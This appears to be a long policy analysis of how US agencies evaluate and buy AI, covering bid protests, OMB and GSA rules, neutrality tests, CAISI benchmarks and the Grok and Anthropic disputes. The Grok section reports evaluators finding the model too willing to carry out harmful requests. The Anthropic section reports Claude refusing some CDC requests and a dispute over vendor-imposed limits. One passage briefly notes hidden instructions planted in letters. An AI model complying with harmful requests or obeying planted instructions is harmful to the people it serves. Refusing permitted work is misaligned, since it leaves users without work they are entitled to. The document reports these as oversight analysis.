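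An agency can also lose a protest when its records don't support its evaluation. SmallGovCon's *GAO Sustains Protest Due to Agency’s Inadequate Documentation and Unequal Evaluation* describes a protest by SOSi, a company whose oral presentation had lowered the evaluators' confidence in it. The agency couldn't point to anything in the recordings of the presentations, or elsewhere in the record, that supported this finding, and GAO sustained the protest.

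### What GAO does with a split team

In the clearest cases that have reached GAO, the decision-maker agreed with the dissenters. GAO's *TruLogic, Inc* (2006) describes an Air Force team that split over software for electronic technical manuals, with each side writing its own report. The majority recommended TruLogic. They doubted that another bidder, CTI, could provide some functions, such as search and bookmarks, because its demonstration disk didn't fully show them, and they found some of the screens hard to use. The minority recommended CTI because they thought it had explained in writing how it would provide the functions, which the request for proposals allowed for any function missing from the disk. They also noted that the request hadn't asked for ease of use.

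The authority read both reports and sided with the minority. He raised CTI's rating, credited it with strengths that the majority had overlooked, and decided that TruLogic's better product wasn't worth a 27% higher price. TruLogic protested that he had manipulated the evaluation and had written more paragraphs about CTI than about TruLogic. The Air Force answered that he needed the space to explain why he disagreed with the majority. After a hearing, GAO found that CTI's written answers supported the minority's view, and it denied the protest.

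AI buyers can expect the same disagreement between testers who trust only what they have seen a product do and testers who accept the vendor's written explanation. The Air Force minority interpreted the request better, but GAO's ruling doesn't show that CTI's software turned out well.

The authority in that case answered the majority point by point. GAO doesn't seem to require as much. PubK's *The Evaluation Team Could Not Reach Consensus Ratings* summarises a protest by IT Concepts, which had lost a Forest Service order to Agility Technologies. Two of the three evaluators had "some confidence" in Agility's past performance, and the third had high confidence. The contracting officer adopted the third evaluator's rating. IT Concepts argued that she or he should have addressed the uncertainty between the evaluators, but GAO found no problem, noting that both sides had found strengths in Agility's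 record.

The contracting officer had disclosed the majority's view in the award document, which listed several strengths, no weaknesses and one uncertainty about Agility's experience with personnel computer systems, according to the decision text in OrangeSlices AI's *Decision released in USDA Forest Service organizational management and support services requirement*. An official who sides with the majority probably has to explain even less, so a housing agency that wants its decision-maker to answer the fifth tester in writing should require it in its own rules.

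Companies have a harder time protesting when the report omits an individual evaluator's view. Management and Technical Services Alliance, a joint venture, complained that individual evaluators had found strengths in its proposal that the agency "removed" from the team's report. PubK reports that GAO denied this part of the protest because individual ratings commonly differ from the consensus. The evaluators may have changed their minds, but the consensus report alone wouldn't show whether their colleagues had persuaded or outnumbered them.

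GAO doesn't appear to have ruled on a case in which a minority report was missing. To bring one, a losing company would first have to find out that someone had disagreed, and there may be no record of the disagreement if the chair talked the dissenter out of writing anything.

### The EU's scientific panel

The European Union has set up a much larger group of outside experts, though not to advise on procurement. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, created a scientific panel to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June. They held a special meeting on 9 October that covered incidents of loss of control of models, among other things, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and 60 experts are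 unlikely to agree on such a subject.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which sets the rules for the panel, has no provision on divergent views, so it neither gives outvoted experts a right to attach a dissent nor forbids one. It leaves voting to the panel's own rules of procedure, including votes by "silence procedure", in which a text normally passes unless someone objects by a deadline. The panel adopts those rules by simple majority, but only if its secretariat proposes and agrees to them. The AI Office, which receives the panel's advice, runs the secretariat with the Commission's Joint Research Centre, so a right to dissent would need the office's consent.

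For each task, the Commission may appoint a rapporteur (lead author) and two contributors, so three people could do most of the writing. The secretariat publishes the panel's opinions unless that would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Without a rule on dissent, readers may not know whether all 60 experts supported an opinion or only 35.

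The regulation gives minorities some power to act. One third of the members (20 of 60) can authorise a rapporteur to ask the AI Office for documents from a model's developer, though the office may refuse. Three members can request a hearing with outside groups.

The panel's most serious power is the "qualified alert", a formal warning about a risky model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model or designate it as posing systemic risk. Issuing one takes a simple majority of the members, or 31 votes in a panel of 60. If only 29 experts wanted to issue an alert after a loss-of-control incident, the AI Office would receive no alert, and the regulation wouldn't require anyone to record their votes or reasons. Officials would probably hear about the split anyway, since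 they help run the secretariat, but they would have no duty to respond to it. When the panel issues an alert, the AI Office has two weeks to process it.

The European AI Board, made up of member state representatives, has more detailed rules but offers little more room for dissent. Under the *Rules of Procedure of the European Artificial Intelligence Board* (2024), members aim for consensus and otherwise decide by simple majority. Before a vote, members can make statements, which the Board must take into account when it finalises the text. In a written vote, a member who doesn't reply in time counts as agreeing. An outvoted country has no right to attach its reasons to the adopted opinion, but its objection may appear in the published minutes, in a summary drafted by the AI Office.

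## What must agencies check, and who does the testing?

A tester who dissents needs evidence, such as a file that the chatbot misread or a claim that the vendor couldn't back up. Since April 2025, the White House and the largest buying agencies have issued several sets of rules about that evidence. These rules, which have probably produced more documents than test results so far, cover what a vendor must disclose, what an agency may test and what happens when a model falls short.

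### Is the use high-impact?

Three OMB memoranda apply to the housing agency's chatbot. M-25-21 covers using AI and M-25-22 covers buying it, and both date from 3 April 2025. M-26-04, from December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral.

M-25-21 affects the purchase before the agency asks for bids, because Vought told agencies to work out early whether a system is likely to have a high-impact use. OMB presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact, including decisions about who gets public housing or keeps a benefit. An official who thinks the chatbot falls outside the definition must explain why in writing to the Chief AI Officer, who can reverse the judgment at any time. The agency must also publish a summary of the official's reasoning.

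If the use is high-impact, the agency writes the impact assessment described earlier. The assessment must compare the chatbot's expected benefits with how officers work now, and cover data quality, costs and the effects on claimants' privacy and civil rights. Once the chatbot is running, the agency must monitor it and train the officers who use it. Claimants must have access to a timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal.

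Agencies also need a schedule for repeating the assessment. OMB expects them to reassess after a "significant modification", meaning an update that changes the AI's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. They can do this only if they know about the update.

The independent reviewer's comments on the assessment are the closest thing in these rules to a minority opinion. But the reviewer works for the same agency, and the official who accepts the risk doesn't have to reply to them. A reviewer who doesn't run the chatbot may also miss the failures that worried the fifth tester.

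If a high-impact use doesn't meet these minimum practices, the agency must stop using the AI. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they complied. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies it, though OMB gives no figure for either limit. The Chief AI Officer, whose job also includes promoting AI in the agency, can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Each waiver needs a public summary and annual recertification.

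### What a buyer can demand

M-25-22 applies to requests for proposals issued from 30 September 2025. It directs agencies to seek demonstrations under realistic working conditions, including on the agency's own network, and to consider building a test environment there. For the housing agency, this could mean testing with old claim files that are as badly scanned as those officers normally handle, on the computers they use.

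If the use may be high-impact, the agency should require enough information from vendors to complete its impact assessment. The contract must also set out how the vendor tests its product, and it can't prohibit officials from sharing those methods or the results within the agency. For example, a tester in one regional office could warn a tester in another that the vendor's accuracy figure came from short, typed documents.

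After the award, the agency must be able to test the system regularly, for example every quarter. The vendor must either give the agency the access and time to do this or run the tests itself under close supervision, with results detailed enough for someone else to verify or reproduce where practicable.

The memorandum says little about penalizing vendors whose products perform poorly. Vought encouraged agencies to tie payment to performance and to decide in advance what would make them stop using a system, such as rising costs or falling accuracy. A housing agency without these terms in its contract would probably have to wait for the contract to expire.

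Common commercial software with some AI built in, such as a word processor that suggests text, is exempt, but a word processor that people use mainly for its AI probably isn't. Agencies have to judge where the exemption ends, and vendors can change a product's status by adding features.

### Truthful and neutral models

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04, carries out President Trump's July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and repeats its two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it should be a nonpartisan tool, and its developers should not intentionally build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks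 for them or can readily see them.

The rule covers every language model an agency buys, for any use except national security systems, which fall under other policies. Agencies that download a model under a free open-source licence only have to do some due diligence.

Vendors must supply at least four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, the system or its data, usually called a "card"
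- guides for users
- a way to report answers that break the principles

A card typically describes the model's training, known risks and benchmark scores. Large developers already publish most of this, so the minimum adds little to what the housing agency could find on its own.

The agency can ask for more if the use warrants it. OMB suggests asking for the hidden instructions that shape the model's answers, the kinds of output its filters block, and the methods and results of any bias tests. Agencies can also ask about training done outside the United States and changes made to satisfy a foreign regulator. They should avoid demanding a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behaviour.

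The vendor supplies all of this information. OMB requires the agency to obtain enough information to determine whether the model complies, but doesn't require it to run any tests. An agency that buys through a reseller may get less, because the reseller can pass on only what the developer shares. If a model violates the principles and the vendor refuses to correct it, the agency can terminate the contract for default. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

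Some departments have gone further. DOE's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to the Department of Energy's contracting officers, includes a clause that requires the contractor to test for political and demographic bias and to check every year that the system still complies. The contractor must also give written notice before any change likely to affect accuracy, neutrality or safety. If the contractor doesn't fix a problem within a set period, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions and record the failure in the company's past performance, which evaluators will read in later competitions. The clause doesn't yet cover the contractors that manage and operate the department's sites, because the rule is hard to apply to research.

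### GSA's clause, from March to October

Other agencies order under GSA's agreements, so its contract language affects them too. On 6 March 2026, GSA published a draft clause for AI purchases and gave companies two weeks to comment. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026), a law firm's analysis, warned that commercial AI companies would face substantial new obligations. The draft would have barred all foreign-made AI components, stopped vendors from refusing requests because of their own discretionary policies, and let the government use the AI for any lawful purpose. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* linked the last term to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

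GSA rewrote the draft in June and again in September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describe these versions.

| | March draft | June draft | Issued 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which purchases | Any contract for AI capabilities | A language model processes government data | A language model is a material feature and handles government data directly |
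| Foreign AI | Banned | Preference for models from US companies | Preference for US models, and disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
| Neutrality | Must follow the "Unbiased AI Principles" | Must be truthful and neutral, with no partisan bias added in training or set-up | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension by the government | For breaking the clause | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
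| Vendor's bill for shutting the system down | "Reasonable" costs | Capped | Capped at 25% of the order |

Vendors got most of what they wanted on scope and neutrality, and a company now promises less about its model's politics. But the government's power to suspend a model grew between June and September, and GSA no longer has to show a performance problem first.

The final clause also lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The vendor has seven calendar days to report any material change that makes the model more biased, less safe or less accurate. This is slower than the Energy Department's advance notice, so the housing agency's officers could use a worse chatbot for several days before the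 vendor tells them.

Vendors have 72 hours to report a known material breach of the clause. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that if a system searches documents or works through several steps, the clause also requires it to make available a summary of the steps it recorded. This could be quite useful to testers because it might show, for example, that the chatbot never opened the scanned medical report. The summary doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

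The company that signs the contract is responsible for all this even when another company built the model, as Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out. A small firm that sells the housing agency a chatbot built on a large company's model will need that company to tell it about changes and security incidents, but may not have much leverage over that company.

The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 as a deviation from GSA's regulation, and a formal rule will follow after another round of public comment. Contracting officers can already add the clause to existing contracts.

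### The Pentagon's templates

The Pentagon issued its own instructions for M-26-04 on 20 October 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline for agencies to update their policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes three templates. One is a memorandum in which the office that wants the AI chooses which disclosures it needs. The other two contain wording for the request for proposals, which tells vendors what documents to submit, and for the contract.

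The documents are largely those on OMB's lists, and the requirements also apply to subcontractors that help provide the AI. The contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about an answer that seems to break the principles, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. Compliance is a material term of the contract, so the department can act against a vendor that refuses to correct a violation.

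Army, Navy and Air Force buyers may adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase. This makes sense because a tool that summarises security incidents hardly needs the political tests that a public-facing chatbot might. But two commands buying the same model could ask for quite different evidence. Lyskawa (2026), in *DOD's New AI Procurement Guidance Could Stifle Competition*, reported that the broad language could lead officials to apply it unevenly and could deter smaller companies from bidding.

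### Can anyone measure neutrality?

OMB's main example of a bias test is the prompt pair. A tester writes two requests that differ only in their political direction, such as "write the best case for raising housing benefit" and "write the best case for cutting it", and compares the answers. If the model writes a page for one and refuses the other, the tester has found a real asymmetry. An agency that serves the whole public has good reason to run this test, and it is easy to run and repeat because software can count refusals, lengths and disclaimers across thousands of pairs.

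The harder cases are questions of fact. Suppose an officer asks whether cutting the benefit would increase homelessness. If most of the research supports one answer, an accurate reply will please one party more than the other, and giving both sides equal space will mislead the officer. The truth-seeking principle favours the accurate reply. To score that reply for neutrality, a tester must first decide what the research supports, and people with different politics may well disagree about that.

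Compliance is also hard to check because the order forbids developers to encode partisan judgments *intentionally*. Testers can find a slant in a model's answers, but they can't tell from the answers whether anyone put it there on purpose. The hidden instructions and training methods that OMB lets agencies request are better evidence of intent, although a slant can also come from the training text without anyone having chosen it.

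OMB also sets no pass mark. The DOE clause defines neutrality as not systematically favouring or disfavouring "any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default, but doesn't specify how large a difference counts as systematic. Without a threshold, the vendor and the agency can disagree about whether the same results breach the contract.

Critics made this point while GSA was revising its clause. In August 2026 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and three other advocacy groups urged GSA to drop the requirements, which EPIC (2026) called "ill-defined". After GSA removed most of them, Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, said in FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* that the changes reflected how "unworkable" the requirement was, technically and contractually.

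Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that she wants evaluations for bias. She objected to putting bias in the same sentence as "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase she said could mean different things to different people and become a pretext for dropping a company. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought even the softer wording about accuracy and objectivity could serve an administration's political agenda.

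The critics have the better argument about contracts. Prompt pairs can measure whether a model treats opposite requests alike, so an agency could write a workable requirement by publishing a set of pairs and limiting the difference in treatment. But terminating a vendor because its model isn't neutral in some broader sense would rely on one official's judgment. That judgment matters more now that GSA has the right to suspend a model at any time without citing a score.

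### GSA, CAISI and USAi

Most agencies can't test a frontier model in any depth, so GSA does some of the work for them on USAi, its platform where agencies can try models from several companies. The housing agency could give each model the same old file, with the claimant's details removed, and compare the summaries before committing to a supplier. This would compare the models but not finished chatbots.

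GSA also runs its own tests on the leading models. Its officials told GAO that they repeat a set of performance tests to see how results change over time and whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. They were also testing reliability before awarding multi-year contracts. Agencies pay for usage instead of buying a licence for every employee, and the price depends on how complex the work is, so an office that mostly drafts appointment letters shouldn't have to pay for the most sophisticated features.

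In March 2026 GSA brought in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing body, which was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. GSA announced that, under their agreement, CAISI provides tools and advice on methods, and helps GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models in real federal work. The two also plan to write guidelines and checklists for other agencies.

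Under the agreement, GSA evaluates the models and CAISI gives it technical advice. If a CAISI specialist thought GSA had chosen a poor benchmark, they could tell GSA, but outsiders might never find out. GSA's spokesman didn't respond when FedScoop asked how the agency currently evaluates models, what its scoring criteria would be and whether it would publish the results. It was also unclear whether the tests would check for the ideological bias described in Trump's order.

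Other parts of the government are building tests of their own. In July 2026, NIST launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which uses secret test data. According to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026), it grades models in selected areas, so a buyer whose task falls outside them will still need its own test.

In March 2026, the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US spy agencies, asked companies to propose broader testing software that could connect to any vendor's model and run tests defined by the government, up to the top secret level. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026), the tests for the project, called Mystic Depot, should be hard to game, use open models as a baseline, and check whether a person working with the AI does better than either alone. The housing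 agency would want to know this too, because an officer who trusts a fluent summary may miss something she would have found by reading the file.

### How CAISI decides that a model is eight months behind

CAISI also publishes its own evaluations, mostly of Chinese models. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek publishes the model's weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run it.

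According to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), CAISI itself ran the model on rented chips, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. It tested the model on nine benchmarks covering cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It compared the model with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, and with Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

Live in the Future, a website on AI and labour, reports that CAISI chose the tests before seeing any results. Two of the nine were hard for developers to train on. ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, used questions only partly available to outsiders, and CAISI itself built PortBench, a software engineering test.

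Raw percentages on nine different tests are hard to combine, since 60% on one may be a better result than 90% on another. CAISI therefore used a method based on item response theory, which examiners also use to put students who sat different versions of a test on one scale. The method gives every task a difficulty and every model an ability, and finds the numbers that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. Doolpa reports that CAISI used the simplest version, in which the chance of success depends only on the gap between the two:

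odds of success = 3^(gap ÷ 200)

The gap is the model's ability minus the task's difficulty, in points. On CAISI's scale, every additional 200 points triples the model's odds of success. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has odds of 1 to 1, or a 50% chance. At a gap of 200 points, the odds are 3 to 1, or 75%, and at 400 points they are 9 to 1, or 90%. The second 200 points raise the chance by less than the first because there is less room left to improve.

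To express gaps in ability in months, CAISI plotted models by date and ability. It used results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks, more than the nine it ran on DeepSeek, and fitted trend lines by least squares, the standard method for finding the straight line closest to a set of points. A model's lag is its horizontal distance from the American trend line, which shows how long ago the best American models were about as good.

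Suppose, with invented numbers, that the American line rises by 25 points a month and a Chinese model is 200 points below it, or eight months behind. If the line rose by 50 points a month, the same gap would equal only four months, but the model would be just as likely to fail a given task. Buyers should therefore pay more attention to the points than to the months, which depend partly on how quickly American companies are improving.

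By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek V4 was roughly as capable as the best models American companies offered eight months before the test. That was about August 2025, when GSA reported its first government-wide chatbot agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. DeepSeek V4 may be good enough for drafting appointment letters, and it won on cost, according to Doolpa's headline. But GSA's clause and OMB's policy of buying American would still make it an awkward choice.

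Live in the Future contrasts the eight-month figure with a gap of 2.7% between American and Chinese models on public benchmarks, and treats this as a serious disagreement. The two figures are in different units and may both be right, because a few percentage points can represent several months of progress when the leading models all score above 90% on an easy test. Some of the difference could also come from test questions leaking into training data.

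A single ability score also hides differences between subjects. A model could match the American models in mathematics but trail them badly in cyber operations. This matters to the housing agency because none of the five subjects involves reading a claimant's file. A high score in natural sciences is only weak evidence that a model can handle a surgeon's letter.

CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, and the US government wants American AI to win, so Chinese developers might doubt CAISI's choice of tests. Publishing the method makes that choice easier to challenge, particularly when the model is open and outsiders can run it themselves. A buyer can't check a closed model this way and has to rely on the access the company grants.

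CAISI's later assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, covers not only capability but also safeguards and how secure the model is when it acts on a user's behalf. This is closer to what an agency needs if its chatbot will read letters from strangers, because a letter might contain a hidden instruction.

### Missing experts and missing notes

Someone at the agency still has to decide which of these results matter for its own task, and few people can. For its April 2026 report, GAO studied the departments of Commerce, Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs, and GSA. Officials at all five said they had trouble getting access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers.

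GAO examined 13 AI purchases and 44 related contracts and agreements, too few to represent the whole government. But it picked the Defense and Homeland Security departments partly because their AI buying was relatively mature, so smaller agencies with less experience are probably worse off.

The shortage also causes problems after an agency signs a contract. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which protects federal networks, relies on specialists to oversee the vendor of its system for detecting unusual network activity, and its work was delayed because it had trouble getting them. Without specialists, the housing agency could collect every document that M-26-04 allows and still not notice that a benchmark in the vendor's card doesn't test long files.

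An agency that buys AI in a hurry may also be unable to require testing. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) needed AI to help local communities plan for natural disasters. Because a new contract would have taken too long, FEMA ordered under an existing one, then found that it couldn't require the vendor to run tests after the award to improve the planning features.

The Pentagon learned a similar lesson from Maven, a programme that uses AI to find potential targets in images. It started Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology quickly, and officials couldn't hold vendors to their weekly deliveries. The programme later awarded small contracts to several companies to test their products before awarding larger ones, and started writing performance measures into its contracts. A housing agency could copy this cheaply by paying two vendors for a month's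 trial on the same files.

An agency can reject a model for its price before its accuracy becomes an issue. The Army rejected proposed targeting software for a new combat vehicle. Licences would have cost about $300,000 per vehicle each year, or more than $500 million a year across the fleet.

Other buyers could learn from this, but few agencies record it. Defense, Homeland Security, the VA and GSA had no policy requiring officials to collect lessons from AI purchases, and all four agreed with GAO's recommendation to adopt one. M-25-22 had already required GSA to build a shared repository for such material, open only to the executive branch, but officials at the four agencies said they weren't prepared to contribute.

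The VA bought a tool that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. It dropped the tool in January 2023 because it didn't improve on existing systems enough to justify the cost. Nobody documented the lessons, although the VA was making several other AI purchases for suicide prevention.

FEMA staff told the vendor that the damage-assessment model had trouble with dwelling types, but they didn't document the problem. They also expected the model to do worse on images from regions it hadn't been trained on. FEMA kept the vendor for another 12 months. Colleagues elsewhere in the country who used the same contract after a disaster would have had no written warning. FEMA had retired the tool by February 2026.

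## How are models chosen without a competition?

Like FEMA's planning tool, most frontier models have reached federal agencies without a competition. No evaluation board compared them, and no source selection authority signed a decision explaining why one was better than another. GSA negotiated with each company separately, and the Pentagon used agreements that fall outside the ordinary contracting rules. In February 2026, President Trump ended one company's access with a social media post.

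### OneGov and USAi

Through its OneGov programme, GSA negotiates government-wide agreements directly with technology companies. The programme began in April 2025 and soon included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In September 2025 GSA added Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025), Grok would cost 42 cents per organisation until March 2027, while OpenAI was charging $1 a year for ChatGPT.

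The housing agency's contracting officer could order both chatbots for $1.42 without seeking other offers, because that total is far below the amount at which the rules require officials to do so.

GSA didn't have to rank the companies because it could sign with all of them. No company lost a contest, so none had an obvious reason to protest and force GSA to open its files. GSA announces these agreements in press releases, which give the price but don't compare the models. Josh Gruenbaum, commissioner of GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, answered publicly for the Grok agreement.

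The Grok deal set the price an agency would pay, and the housing agency would still need its network and task approvals, although Axios' *Trump admin to use Elon Musk's Grok chatbot for government business* (2025) reported the deal as approval for official use at every agency.

Getting onto USAi was harder. Zach Whitman, who led GSA's AI work, told FedScoop that GSA approved families of models once they had passed its evaluation sets. He said GSA would test Grok 3 and Grok 4 together and take the results to a separate safety board, which would judge whether the models met its standards before officials could use them on USAi. GSA doesn't appear to have published the board's conclusions about any model.

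### Other transactions

The Pentagon can avoid most federal purchasing rules by using an "other transaction", a legally binding agreement that isn't a standard procurement contract. Congress let it use these agreements for prototypes, partly to attract companies that stay away from government work because of the paperwork. The department should use competition as far as practicable, but it doesn't need an evaluation board or the kind of written trade-off that a source selection requires. If it awarded the prototype competitively and the prototype succeeds, it can move to full production without another competition. GAO will generally consider only whether the department was entitled to use an other transaction, not whether it picked the right company.

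In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. According to Senator Warren's office (2025), a former Pentagon contracting official said that xAI's award "came out of nowhere" when other companies had been under consideration for months. This is one person's recollection, and a late addition can be a good choice. In a competitive source selection, however, the official responsible would have explained in a signed decision why xAI deserved the award.

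Others objected to the lack of testing. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety researcher, argued in the AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that military and safety-critical systems have always required an independent assessment of what companies claim. The best reply is that a prototype is itself a test. The $200 million is a ceiling, and the department can spend very little on a model that does badly. But the results only help the next buyer if someone records them.

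### Buying tokens

In 2026 the Treasury Department planned to buy tokens, the units companies use to bill for a model. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, and companies charge for both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. Suppose the housing agency's 60,000 files a year average 50,000 tokens each. The chatbot would read 3 billion tokens a year, which would cost $9,000 at an invented price of $3 per million, plus the cost of writing the summaries.

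Paying this way makes it easy to start small and to stop. It can also separate the choice of model from the purchase. If the tokens work with several models, a contracting officer decides how much use to buy and from whom, but whoever configures the software chooses the model. In the housing agency, that might be an IT manager who switches to a cheaper model. No rule would treat the switch as a selection, though it could change the summaries more than the original contract did. The agency would at least need a log of which model processed which file, so that a tester who found a bad summary could tell which model had produced it.

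### What happened to the warnings about Grok

By early 2026, evaluators in several parts of the government had objected to Grok. The main public account is The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relies largely on anonymous sources. Musk and xAI didn't respond to the newspaper.

A GSA team that studies AI wrote a report on Grok and sent it to senior officials. The team found that Grok was too willing to carry out harmful requests when it ran without extra filters. It said these safety failures weren't confined to unusual cases and showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations". The concerns reached Ed Forst, the head of GSA, according to Futurism.

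GSA kept Grok off USAi, largely because of safety concerns, but continued selling it to every agency. Gruenbaum told the Journal that GSA evaluates frontier models rigorously, had followed its established procedures and would keep Grok "on schedule", which probably refers to GSA's catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. He didn't explain why the problems in the report were acceptable. GSA officials were also told to put xAI's logo on USAi, so the site displayed the logo without offering Grok.

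The evaluators had the most influence where a model had to pass their tests to be accepted. The OneGov agreement didn't depend on those tests, so their report was only advice in that case.

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to pursue Grok under the Biden administration. The Journal's sources said its concerns included weak guardrails, training data that was hard to trace and too little red-teaming by xAI. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that intercepts foreign communications, reviewed several models in November 2024 and found security concerns with Grok that Anthropic's Claude didn't have. Matthew Johnson, the department's chief of responsible AI, led a team that sent memos about Grok's safety up the chain of command. He resigned in February 2026, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought. That month, a Pentagon spokesman said the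 department looked forward to putting Grok on GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, "in the very near future".

The decision-makers may have had good reasons. The NSA had reviewed a model older than Grok 3 and Grok 4. Officials had found Grok useful for playing the enemy in war games. xAI had also agreed to let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, which Anthropic had refused to do. In a source selection, the authority would have had to document such reasons.

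No such explanation is public for Grok. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 15 March to ask for the reported agreement on using Grok in classified systems. She also asked how the department had addressed the concerns of GSA, the NSA and Johnson, and whether it had done any test and evaluation of Grok. In a formal competition, the evaluation report would normally show whether this had been done.

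None of these accounts describes harm from Grok in government work, so they don't show who judged better. Three groups of evaluators objected in writing, and the purchase went ahead without a public reply to any of them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, by contrast, the model had done well with its evaluators. The fullest public account is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for top secret work after 18 months of vetting. In June 2025 Claude also received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified information.

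In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

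Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with the company.

The government argued that elected leaders and their commanders should decide which lawful operations to carry out, and that a supplier shouldn't have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said the company had told officials in December that they would have to call it in real time to get an exception to its limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. In 2025, Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The government argued that because Anthropic trains the model, the company could build its own moral judgments into a new version without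 telling anyone, and that soldiers could die if Claude refused a task in combat. The government also said that not buying from Anthropic wouldn't be enough, because other contractors could still build Claude into what they sell.

Anthropic argues that it restricted only two uses, both for technical reasons. It thought Claude was too unreliable to choose human targets by itself and that existing law hadn't anticipated what AI can do with data on Americans. Similar limits had been in place for two years while the government praised the product. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the military has installed it. The department and its contractors test each new version before using it. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic fixed the problem. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that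 the company had no objection to the military operation and had offered to help the department move to another supplier. Anthropic argued that the designation punished it for criticising the government in public, without notice or a chance to reply.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic challenged his use of each in a different court. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, declined to suspend the designation made under the other statute. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its technology during a war than to one company's financial losses, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

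On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. She rejected the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled for five agencies, including the VA and NASA, on a claim about their own orders, because the record didn't show they had made a final decision.

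Four weeks later, two of three D.C. Circuit judges sided with the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Comparisons of the rulings by law firms and legal publishers include the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

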